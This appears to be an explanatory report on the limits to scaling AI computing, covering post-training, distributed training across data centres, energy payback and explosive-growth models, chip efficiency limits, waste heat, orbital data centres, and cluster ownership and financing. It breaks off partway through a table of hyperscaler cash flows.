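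Training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers improve it at particular tasks, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for teaching models to reason made post-training far more productive.

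Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. A developer that once spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same amount as before on post-training. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark. OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, specialised data and time, and its rivals were already ahead in coding.

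OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though the final run was smaller. Only a small part of such budgets pays for the run that produces a finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put that part at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12% and 23% for Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

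A developer could therefore make its largest run several times larger by cancelling experiments, without buying any chips. Developers evidently think the experiments are worth more than a larger run. The main weakness of the 2030 forecasts is their assumption that companies will keep putting more computation into a single run as long as they physically can.

Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary. By one estimate, computation for post-training was growing tenfold every four months and would soon match pretraining. After that, more post-training would mean a larger run. By this reasoning, GPT-6 would probably use more computation than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, but the list of known runs does not show whether it did, because GPT-6 could be larger than GPT-4.5 and still smaller than Grok 4.

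### How to split a run across distant sites

If no single site has enough power, a developer can divide each batch of training data among several. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and uses its share of the data to calculate a gradient, which indicates how each parameter should change. The sites then combine their gradients and make the same update to every copy. Chips within a site have to exchange results layer by layer, but the sites can be far apart because they exchange gradients only once per batch.

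Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run across 23 data centres in the eastern United States. The data centres sit beside gas power plants that each have 300–800 MW to spare, and 4,800 km of optical fibre connects them. Together they hold about 3.7 million chips, which train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run needs 1.8 million batches, and each must take no more than 4.8 seconds for the run to finish in 100 days. Exchanging gradients must take less than about a quarter of a second per batch to add at most 5% to the run's length.

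Two things use up that time. Light in fibre takes 5 microseconds per kilometre, or 24 milliseconds for the whole network. The gradients themselves, at 16 bits for each parameter, take longer to send. With a connection of 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second between neighbouring sites, the total is

*24 ms + (72 × 10¹² × 16 ÷ 6 × 10¹⁵) s ≈ 24 ms + 192 ms ≈ 220 ms.*

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. But Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

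The batch size is the least certain assumption. The figure of 1.1 billion tokens is extrapolated from much smaller experiments, while DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million. A batch that small would take only 0.27 seconds to process, so a 0.22-second gradient exchange after each one would make the run about 80% longer, unless the sites had faster connections or could exchange gradients while they computed.

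This 10 GW run performs 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a quarter of the 2024 analysis's forecast for 6 GW. The total is lower because the example uses chips that were on sale in 2025 and lasts 100 days, whereas the older forecast assumed the more efficient chips of 2030 and a run more than twice as long.

Companies have demonstrated distributed training only on a much smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data-centre buildings near one another. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training between two data centres 1,000 km apart, using a model with 340 billion parameters, about a two-hundredth of the size in the example. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster because no single cluster had enough computing power. "We had to go to multicluster training," its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said in a discussion quoted in the web notes *GPT 4.5*. The quotation does not include the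 distance between the clusters. Microsoft plans to link its Fairwater sites and other large data centres for distributed training.

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. A 10-gigabit-per-second business connection could exchange gradients within a second only for models of up to about 560 million parameters. Volunteers and small companies do train models over the internet, and the computation they use is growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI doubts that it will match what the leading developers use this decade.

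Even with dedicated fibre, companies would rather build one large campus, because every long-distance link can fail and a network across several states needs permits in all of them. But smaller sites are easier to power. Utilities hesitate to build gigawatts of supply for a customer that might go bankrupt, and American connection requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months. Epoch AI expects developers to secure the largest sites they can and to split runs mainly above 10 GW. Splitting a run lets a developer use spare capacity in many places, where it exists, but the run still needs at least as much electricity in total.

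### More reinforcement learning and more inference

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining. Most of its computation goes into generating attempts at problems, which is the same work as inference. A distant site can generate attempts on its own, send back the text and occasionally receive an updated model, without exchanging gradients after every batch. If this kind of training keeps growing, the power available at the largest single site will be less of a limit on the size of a training run.

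However, reinforcement learning uses chips less fully than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, for which their appendix gives a lower range of 1–10%. If chips reached 25% in pretraining and 10% in reinforcement learning, for example, reinforcement learning would take two and a half times as many chip-hours for the same number of FLOP. Developers could therefore build as much power capacity as the forecasts project and still fall short of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

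Long tasks would also bring back the problem of sequential steps. A model writes one token at a time, so extra chips allow more attempts at once but do not make a single attempt much faster. Suppose each attempt takes a million tokens at 100 tokens a second, or almost three hours. Nine months would then fit about 2,400 rounds of attempts and updates, compared with 1.8 million updates in the 23-site example. Developers can overlap the rounds, but then the model learns from attempts made by an older version of itself.

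A single training run is also becoming harder to define. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total could reasonably include some of the larger model's computation. Epoch AI leaves that question open.

Chips used for inference are unavailable for training. The 2024 analysis assumed that a developer could put 80% of its computing into training, but OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of that year, so it could have given a single run a little under 1 GW if it had stopped all its other research.

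OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and it planned to spend about three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025. If its capacity kept tripling every year, it would reach 20 GW in early 2028, and half of that would be enough for a 10 GW run. The same growth would give OpenAI about 460 GW at the end of 2030, almost twice what the IEA expects all the world's data centres to have, so growth has to slow well before then.

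## What would limit an automated economy over decades?

If AI and robots could build chips, power plants and more robots without human labour, energy use could grow about 60-fold before waste heat alone warmed the Earth by nearly 2°C. Energy use would take well over a century to grow that much at 3% a year, and about 16 years at 30% a year. Growth would probably slow before then because some kinds of work and some materials would stay scarce.

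*The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, describes three stages on the way to an automated economy. First AI directs human workers, then robot factories run without people, and finally very small machines build things at the scale of molecules. It estimates that robot factories using today's physical technology could reproduce about once a year, and that the small machines might eventually do so in days or weeks.

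### The energy payback bound

Under the copy of *The Industrial Explosion* on LessWrong, an online forum, a reader objected that solar-powered factories cannot multiply faster than their panels can supply the energy to make new panels. The energy payback time, T, is how long a power plant takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. If all the output goes into building more plants, each gigawatt adds another gigawatt's worth of construction in time T, so the supply P grows like this:

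*dP/dt = P ÷ T, which gives a doubling time of T × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × T*

A payback time of one year allows a doubling every 8.3 months. The doubling takes less than a year because plants finished in the early months help to power the construction of later ones. In practice people also want energy for other purposes, and the doubling time rises in proportion:

| Payback time | All energy reinvested | Half reinvested | A tenth reinvested |
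|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.3 months | 17 months | 6.9 years |
| 10 days | 7 days | 14 days | 69 days |

These are the fastest possible rates, since they leave out construction delays and every other shortage.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, a LessWrong post, calculates how fast real industries could grow at most. It uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others, and assumes that robots and computers replace all workers and that factories run as they would in a national emergency. If solar panels supplied all the electricity, the power industry would take 1.6 years to reproduce itself, so it could double every 13 months at best. The whole economy could double every 17 months. With today's mix of fuels, it could double in about 7 months, but the carbon emissions would be enormous.

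Even if energy were free, the doubling time in the same calculation would fall only from 7 months to about 5.5, because the industries that make steel and machine tools would then limit growth. The first doubling would take longer than later ones. Another part of the series estimates that energy production would need more than two years, and perhaps four, to double after full automation, because today's economy has too few factories that make machinery.

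### Could solar power repay its energy in days?

Most of the material in a solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough. The LessWrong post therefore proposes a system that uses as little material as possible. The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots unroll over the ground and staple down. Two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light strongly, produce the electricity. Batteries store it by turning rust into iron and release it overnight by letting the iron rust again. Aluminium lines carry the electricity 1,000 km.

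Building this system would take about 0.90 megajoules of energy for each watt it delivers on average. The cables and converters account for 0.57 megajoules of that, the batteries for 0.17 and the panel for 0.15. The system would deliver as much energy as it took to build in about 10.4 days.

That figure leaves out the energy needed to build the factories. A factory that lasts for decades spreads this energy over a huge output, but in a fast-growing economy most factories are young and have made little. At a growth rate of λ per day, the average factory is 1/λ days old, so faster growth leaves each one less time to earn back its own energy. The post adds up this burden over all the processes involved, from aluminium smelting to laying panels, and gets

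*λ × (10.4 + 154 × λ) = 1, so λ ≈ 0.054 per day.*

That allows a doubling every 13 days, or every 16 days if the time to build the factories is included. For factories that use as much energy as today's, the post's estimate is 32 days. The choice between low-energy and ordinary factories therefore matters less than the design of the panels and power lines.

Several parts of this system do not yet exist at scale. One battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, while a year of continuous service is 8,760 hours. The author designed the system with help from Anthropic's Claude models and warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously.

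One reader objected in the comments that an earlier calculation in the series assumed only four hours of batteries, far too little for reliable solar power, and the author agreed. The new design stores enough energy for a night, but not for a cloudy week. With five days of storage, the batteries would take nearly ten times as much energy to build, and the payback time would rise from 10 days to about four weeks. That is still far below one year, so the result would hold, though by a smaller margin.

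Materials are a more serious problem. The world uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (TW, or thousands of gigawatts), and the post calculates how much of each element a larger system would contain. Dividing known supplies by those amounts shows roughly where each would run out:

| Element | Known supply (million tonnes) | Power it could support (TW) |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.19 | 60 |
| Iodine | 6.3 | 70 |
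| Tin | 6.0 | 480 |
| Nickel | 140 | 540 |
| Copper | 980 | 1,100 |

These are reserves, the deposits that companies could mine profitably today, and higher prices would enlarge them. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and other panel designs might do without caesium. Copper is a more serious limit. By the post's own figures, even the 1,500 million tonnes in all identified deposits would support only about 1,700 TW, less than 30% of the 6,000 TW that panels on all the world's land could deliver. This contradicts the post's claim that copper would run short only once panels covered most of the land. Since everything lasts only a year, the economy would also have to recover nearly all these metals every year. Another reader calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy. Users would economise long before that, but electronics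 needs some of both.

The longest delays may come from machinery the post does not model in detail. Its author grants that robots and silicon chips have longer supply chains, which might limit growth more than energy does, and readers disagreed about how much this would matter. ASML hopes to build an EUV machine in 15 or 16 weeks. If energy supply doubled every 16 days, it would grow about a hundredfold in that time. An automated economy might build EUV machines faster, but it is hard to believe that chip production could keep up with plastic film. The 16-day doubling time is best taken as evidence that energy need not be the slowest sector.

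### Two models of explosive growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as world output at least 30% above its previous yearly peak, which is about ten times the usual growth rate. In ordinary growth models, the number of workers limits output because an economy cannot manufacture more people. If AI can replace workers, the economy can use its output to build more AI workers, and growth speeds up.

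A simple version of Erdil and Besiroglu's argument depends on the cost of the hardware needed to replace one person. If the economy saves 20% of its output, growth exceeds 30% a year when that hardware costs less than $15,000. They estimate the cost at $15,000, assuming the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which puts growth right at the 30% threshold. If the brain performs 10¹⁶, growth would fall short at 2023 prices. They also assume an H100 has about twice the peak speed used for H100-equivalents elsewhere. Correcting this doubles the cost to $30,000 and raises the required saving rate to about 32%, which some East Asian countries have exceeded. Hardware has become cheaper since 2023, which lowers both the cost and the required saving rate.

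Physical bottlenecks are one of the nine objections they consider. They first estimate the risk from history. Since the agricultural era, growth has sped up about 30-fold and met one new bottleneck, the slowing growth of population. Given that record, a rule of thumb for rare events puts the chance at 40% that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up a further tenfold.

They reduce this estimate after looking at particular resources. By their figures, energy use could grow a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and built-up land could grow nearly a hundredfold. Output growing at 30% a year takes about 18 years to rise a hundredfold, so even an economy that never used land or energy more efficiently could grow explosively for almost two decades. For factories and machines, China has sustained growth of around 10% a year and peaked at 15%, so 30% would be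 twice the fastest pace on record.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that physical bottlenecks are "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth, and they put the odds of such growth this century at about even. Their argument about land and energy is sound, but it shows only that there is room to grow, not that an economy could build fast enough to use that room. The comparison with China is the weakest step, because China could copy technology and buy machines from countries that already had them, while a world economy growing at 30% would have to make everything itself.

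*GATE* (2025), a model built by Epoch AI, puts these ideas into a loop that users can run with their own assumptions. Investment buys chips and pays for research that improves hardware and software. The result is effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better software. Some of it trains larger models, which can do more kinds of task, and the rest runs them:

*digital workers on a task = computing assigned to the task ÷ computing one worker needs*

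Those workers raise output, and part of the output pays for more chips.

The share of tasks that AI can do rises with the logarithm of training computation. In an example with invented numbers, AI can do 10% of tasks today, the share starts to rise at 10³¹ FLOP, and full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in training computation then automates another 18% of tasks, so AI could do 28% at 10³² FLOP and 46% at 10³³. Using more computation to run a model can make up for less training, within limits. Making up for a training run ten times smaller takes 10 to 100 times as much computation to run the model.

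Three things slow the growth of computing in the model. The cost of building chips more than quadruples when the pace doubles, because factories and suppliers take time to expand. About 30% of the computing stock wears out or becomes obsolete every year. Heat also limits how much computing the Earth can support. The model has no separate term for delays in connecting to the grid, but users could count them as part of the cost of expanding quickly.

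GATE also includes an input that nobody can produce more of, such as land, but in its formula this input slows growth only mildly. If land has a weight of 10%, doubling everything else raises output by a factor of 1.87 instead of 2, and ten such doublings still raise it about 500-fold. Output has no maximum in the formula, because enough machines can always make up for too little land. A physical shortage may not work that way, since no number of robots can wire a motor without metal. GATE also assumes an ideal planner who invests for everyone's long-term benefit, which leaves out most of what delays real projects.

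### What if people must still do some of the work?

Economic growth can slow long before energy runs out if some essential tasks still need people. A hospital with unlimited diagnostic software can still offer only as many operations as its surgeons can perform. The same applies to any scarce input that AI cannot supply, such as a court ruling or local consent to a power line.

Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for the size of this effect. Suppose AI does every automated task in unlimited amounts and people move to the share f that remains. Output then rises by a factor of

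*f^((1 − ρ)/ρ),*

where ρ is a negative number that describes how badly the tasks substitute for one another. The further it is below zero, the more a shortage of one task holds back the rest. The table gives the resulting increase in output:

| Share of tasks left to people | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2 | ρ = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16-fold | 8-fold | 5-fold |
| 10% | 100-fold | 32-fold | 16-fold |
| 1% | 10,000-fold | 1,000-fold | 250-fold |

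If energy use rises in step with output, an eightfold increase in output would raise it from 20 to 160 TW, far below any physical ceiling. Growing at 30% a year, the economy would reach that size in eight years and then slow down. A hundredfold increase would raise energy use to 2,000 TW, at which point heat would already be a serious problem. Which limit comes first depends mainly on how much work stays with people and how essential that work is.

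Nobody has good estimates of either. Erdil and Besiroglu think values of ρ below −2 are probably too pessimistic, but the studies they rely on measure how easily capital replaces labour as a whole, not how easily one task replaces another. They accept that explosive growth could fail to occur if a quarter of tasks stayed with people and ρ were around −2.

Their best reply is that scarce human work would delay explosive growth without preventing it. If AI automates a steady 1% of tasks each year, growth is slow at first and very fast near the end, because the last tasks hold everything else back. This reply depends on those tasks eventually becoming automatable, and it does not cover tasks that the law or customers reserve for people. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation could hold for decades against such large economic gains. The Texas pause and New York's moratorium are too recent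 and too local to settle whether it could, but they show that some governments are willing to delay very valuable projects.

Models of ordinary growth give a very different picture. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), an anonymous workshop paper, adds AI computing to a standard model of energy and climate. It projects that American AI data centres will use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050. Changing how strongly customers respond to price moves the 2050 figure by at most 5%, but a stronger response to rising incomes raises it by about 150%, to some 2,100 TWh. All these figures assume that the energy used per FLOP stays fixed. With rapid efficiency gains, electricity demand falls to levels the paper describes as implausible. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to speed up income growth, but none of the paper's scenarios includes this effect, so the two approaches disagree far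 more about the economy than about electricity.

### How efficient can chips become?

More efficient chips would let an economy do more computing without more power, but there is a limit to how efficient today's technology can become. Nearly all processors use CMOS circuits, which are built from pairs of transistors that draw little current except when they switch. Each operation uses energy to switch the transistors and to charge the wires that carry signals between them. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, note that most earlier estimates of the limit concentrated on the transistors. They made one estimate from the energy lost in the wires and another by adding up all the main uses of energy in an ideal processor.

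Combining the two gives a maximum of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, using 4-bit numbers. This estimate is meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues calculate that the limit is about 200 times the efficiency of the processors they compare it with. The gap is larger for whole data centres. Colossus 2 performs about 2.3 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule used by its IT equipment. If a 4-bit operation takes half as much energy as an 8-bit one, the limit is about a thousand times Colossus 2's efficiency.

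If energy efficiency kept doubling every 23 months, as it has recently, a 200-fold gain would take 15 years and a thousandfold gain 19. Progress would probably slow as efficiency neared its limit, as GATE assumes. If computing kept growing after efficiency stopped improving, its electricity use would have to grow at the same rate.

Physics allows much more efficient machines than CMOS. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

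*E = k × T × ln 2*

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T here is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One 4-bit operation at the CMOS limit would use 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, enough to erase about 74,000 bits. A 4-bit multiplication needs to erase far fewer, so a different technology could in principle do much better.

Cooling the chips does not get around Landauer's limit on Earth. Erasing a bit at 30 kelvin releases a tenth as much heat as at 300 kelvin, but an ideal refrigerator uses nine times that amount of energy to pump the heat out into the warmer surroundings, so the total is the same. Reversible computing could avoid the limit because it keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it does not need to erase bits along the way. No one has built a reversible processor that competes with ordinary chips,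 so it would be unwise to count on one in a forecast for the next few decades.

### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use, including for computing, ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 TW, while the Earth absorbs some 120,000 TW of sunlight, so the heat we release directly is about 0.02% of what the planet absorbs. Greenhouse gases warm the planet far more today because they trap heat that would otherwise escape.

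If energy use grew 60-fold, the extra 1,200 TW would equal 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, or 2.4 watts per square metre of its surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps a little under 4 watts per square metre and would warm the planet by about 3°C on central estimates. In proportion, the heat from 1,200 TW would add nearly 2°C, even if none of the energy came from fossil fuels. At 560 watts each, 1,200 TW could run about two trillion digital workers.

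| Level of energy use | Multiple of today's | At 3% growth a year | At 30% growth a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 TW (1% of absorbed sunlight) | 60 | 139 years | 16 years | 6 years |
| 6,000 TW (solar panels on all land) | 300 | 193 years | 22 years | 8 years |

The second row shows less room for energy use to grow than the thousandfold increase Erdil and Besiroglu found. They compare human energy use with all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but panels can cover only land and convert only part of the light. Their figures of 44,000 TW for sunlight and 40 TW for human use also differ considerably from the usual ones. These corrections don't change their conclusion much, because a 300-fold increase is still more than the hundredfold increase they rely on.

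Solar power has an advantage over nuclear power here because it uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but dark panels absorb more of that sunlight than the ground would. Suppose a desert reflects 35% of the light and panels reflect 10%. At an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, the panels would add 50 watts of heat while supplying about 40 watts of electricity. On darker ground that reflects only 15%, they would add 10 watts of heat. A solar economy could grow well past 1,200 TW if its panels were built on dark ground, though covering that much farmland and forest would do other kinds of damage.

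*GATE* combines the heat limit with the efficiency limit to get a ceiling for computing. It multiplies 1% of the solar energy reaching the Earth, about 1,600 TW, by a rounded CMOS limit of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, which gives 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year. All the AI chips sold up to the end of 2026 come to perhaps 52 million H100e. At full speed they would perform about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP a year, so the ceiling is some 60 million times higher.

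At 2.6-fold growth a year, computing would reach the ceiling in about 19 years, which is a good reason to doubt that the growth can last. Efficiency would have to improve roughly 2,000-fold, counting the change from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, and power would have to increase 30,000-fold. AI would then use 80 times as much energy as all of humanity does now. Unless power plants and factories multiply far faster than they do today, the growth of computing will slow long before heat limits it.

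### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to escape the limits of land, grids and weather by putting AI chips on satellites. In a suitable orbit, solar panels receive about 1,360 watts of sunlight per square metre almost all the time, nearly seven times the average at a good site on the ground, so they need no batteries for the night. The satellites also radiate their heat directly into space, so the waste-heat limit no longer applies if only the results of the computing are sent down to Earth.

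Getting rid of the heat takes a lot of surface, because there is no air or water to carry it away. A radiator at 300 kelvin that gives off heat from both sides loses

*2 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ ≈ 830 watts per square metre,*

where 0.9 describes how well its surface radiates. A gigawatt therefore needs at least 1.2 square kilometres of radiators, and more in practice because they also absorb some heat from the Sun and the Earth. The solar panels would be larger still, about 2.9 square kilometres at 25% efficiency. Radiators add weight and cost, but they do not rule the idea out.

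Launch cost is a harder problem for orbital data centres. At 10 kg for every kilowatt supplied to the chips, a gigawatt of satellites would weigh 10,000 tonnes. That would be light for spacecraft with panels, radiators and servers. Launching them at $1,500 per kilogram, a low estimate for today's rockets, would cost $15 billion. An orbital site would save the $12 billion that a gigawatt site on the ground costs without its computers, plus $2.2 billion for five years of electricity. Launch alone would cost more than those savings, even before the cost of the satellites. At $200 per kilogram, launch would cost $2 billion, leaving about $12 billion of the savings to build the satellites, excluding their chips.

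Repairs would be another expense for an orbital site. Operators on the ground have to remove 15% of Blackwell chips. If an orbital site lost the same share, it would lose about $3.9 billion of the $26 billion in servers and networks that each gigawatt requires. More testing before launch could reduce the loss. Inference would be easier to run in orbit than training a large model, which would require very fast links between satellites flying close together.

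Putting computers in orbit would not ease the shortage of memory or EUV machines, since satellites need the same chips as sites on the ground. It would not shorten the energy payback time much either. If a rocket burns 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes of payload, and a satellite weighs 10 kg per kilowatt, the fuel alone adds about two months. That is short compared with the payback time of today's solar panels, but several times the total payback time of the plastic-film design.

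The plans for computing in orbit are so far much larger than what has been launched. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 chip in November 2025. In the same month, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, and its researchers suggested that launch prices might fall to $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. Matching the 30 GW of data centres that the IEA expects the world to build each year would take about eight rocket launches a day, each carrying 100 tonnes.

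## Who owns the clusters, and who pays for them?

The companies that develop the leading AI models mostly don't own the chips that run them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, largely from the five American hyperscalers, which owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The hyperscalers used to pay for new clusters with the cash their businesses earned. In 2026 their spending exceeded that cash, and lenders and new shareholders now supply more of the money.

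### One site, several owners

Three different companies can own the land and buildings, the chips, and the power plant at one site, and the company that runs the models there may own none of them. According to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026), the partnerships that Anthropic and OpenAI announce are for reserved chips, network bandwidth and storage, not property. Some chip owners rent their floor space from landlords called colocation providers.

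At New Carlisle, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them, according to Epoch AI's records. Amazon reportedly built the campus for Anthropic, so there is probably no other large tenant. Amazon depends on Anthropic too. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and the campus had about 700,000 of them at the end of 2025, half of the 1.4 million that Amazon had deployed by early 2026 (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026)).

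Colossus 1 in Memphis belongs to SpaceXAI, which develops its own models in competition with Anthropic. Even so, it agreed in 2026 to rent the whole site to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100e. If that were all Anthropic got, the price would be

*$15 billion ÷ (300,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $5.70 per H100e-hour,*

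more than twice the $2.40 that some developers paid for H100s that year. At $2.40, the same money would rent about 710,000 H100e. Anthropic must therefore be getting some 400,000 H100e at Colossus 2, or paying well above the usual rate, which Epoch AI thinks possible.

At Stargate Abilene, Crusoe is the developer, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Microsoft will own and use the chips in Crusoe's expansion of the same campus. Quartz (2026) describes Stargate as a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, but Epoch AI does not list OpenAI as the owner at any Stargate site.

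These records are better on chips than on buildings or contracts. Epoch AI warns that rental arrangements for individual sites are often secret, and that it sometimes cannot tell who uses a data centre or how much of it they use.

### Shares of ownership and shares of use

The hyperscalers' share rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71%, according to Epoch AI. Older statements that they own "over 60%" fit the earlier date, so the difference probably reflects growth rather than a correction. Google had about a quarter of the world total, and Meta had roughly a tenth. Google's share was 5 million H100e, nearly 4 million of it in TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself.

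Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, less than any of the leading hyperscalers. That excludes computing they rent abroad and chips smuggled past American export controls. One estimate puts the smuggled chips at more than 100,000 in 2024, but closing the gap would take millions of chips. SpaceXAI's two Colossus sites held about 3%, and owners other than SpaceXAI, the Chinese companies and the leading hyperscalers held about a fifth.

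Each developer's share of the computing power in use is harder to estimate because developers seldom disclose it. OpenAI is the best-documented case. Epoch AI estimated from power capacity that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100e. It then checked this against the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, and got 1.64 million. OpenAI's share of the world total depends on how many of the chips sold were already running. If installation took three months, about 16 million H100e were in operation and OpenAI used 11% of them; if it took six months, about 12 million were in operation and OpenAI used 14%.

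| Developer | Computing used at the end of 2025 (H100e) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | Over 1 million | Amazon, Google |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6–0.7 million | SpaceXAI |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's total | Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Perhaps half of Meta's total | Meta |

Together the five probably used 35–45% of the AI computing in operation. The last two rows are rough guesses, since Google and Meta also use their chips to choose advertisements and recommend posts, and Google rents out many of its chips. Anthropic's figure depends on a memo in which OpenAI, its rival, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on computing. Both figures can be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in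 the year or paid less for it, and Amazon's and Google's own chips tend to be cheaper than Nvidia's.

More than half of the world's AI computing power therefore went to other users, such as smaller developers, companies running open models, and recommendation systems. The leading developers can grow faster than the industry by taking over some of that share, but only for a few years. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year and reach 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

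### The price of a gigawatt

Published costs per gigawatt differ partly because they measure different gigawatts. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which leaves out network switches and management machines. Its current figure is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which includes them. With the overheads that Epoch AI uses elsewhere, the two are nearly the same estimate:

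*$44 billion ÷ 1.14 ≈ $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power*

*$38.6 billion ÷ 1.3 ≈ $29.7 billion per gigawatt of facility power*

The investment research firm Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $35 billion, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Close to a third of that goes to mechanical and electrical equipment, including about 6% for generators and turbines, 5% for transformers and 4% for backup power supplies. In Epoch AI's model, the building, land and utility works account for a similar share.

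Companies that sell the equipment give higher figures. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has said a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. The server maker Foxconn estimates up to $47 billion for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, including $32 billion (69%) for 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each (Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). Epoch AI has found that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time, so Foxconn's estimate, if right, would be a clear rise.

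Owning a gigawatt of IT capacity costs about $8.5 billion a year in Epoch AI's model. To recover the purchase price with a return to investors, the owner needs 24% of the cost of servers and networks each year and 13% of the cost of the buildings. Using $26 billion and $12 billion for those costs gives

*0.24 × $26 billion + 0.13 × $12 billion ≈ $7.8 billion,*

and electricity adds about $0.6 billion. The total is very sensitive to how long the chips stay useful. It rises to $13 billion a year if they last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. A lender who accepts chips as security is therefore betting on how quickly better ones will replace them.

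### Did spending overtake cash flow?

In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure (capex), the money they spend on buildings and equipment, was growing about 70% a year. It calculated that their operating cash flow, the money they bring in before investing, was growing about 23% a year. At those rates, capex would overtake operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, making their free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) negative.

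The five companies spent $230 billion in that quarter and took in $199 billion, according to Binance Research figures in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI*. A stronger source, Reuters' analysis of company accounts in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026), also found a shortfall. Capital expenditure was $556.9 billion in the first nine months of the year, against operating cash flow of $542.9 billion. That was the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011.

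The shift from surplus to deficit may have come in the second quarter, as Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports, rather than the third. The deficit was $14 billion over the first nine months and about $32 billion in the third quarter alone, so the first half produced a surplus of roughly $18 billion. The second quarter could still have had a small deficit if the first-quarter surplus was larger than that.

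Epoch AI's dates for the individual companies were less accurate. Most of the cash flows below come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. The Oracle figure is the five companies' total minus the figures for the other four.

| Company | When Epoch AI's trend put capex above cash flow | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
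|---|---|---|
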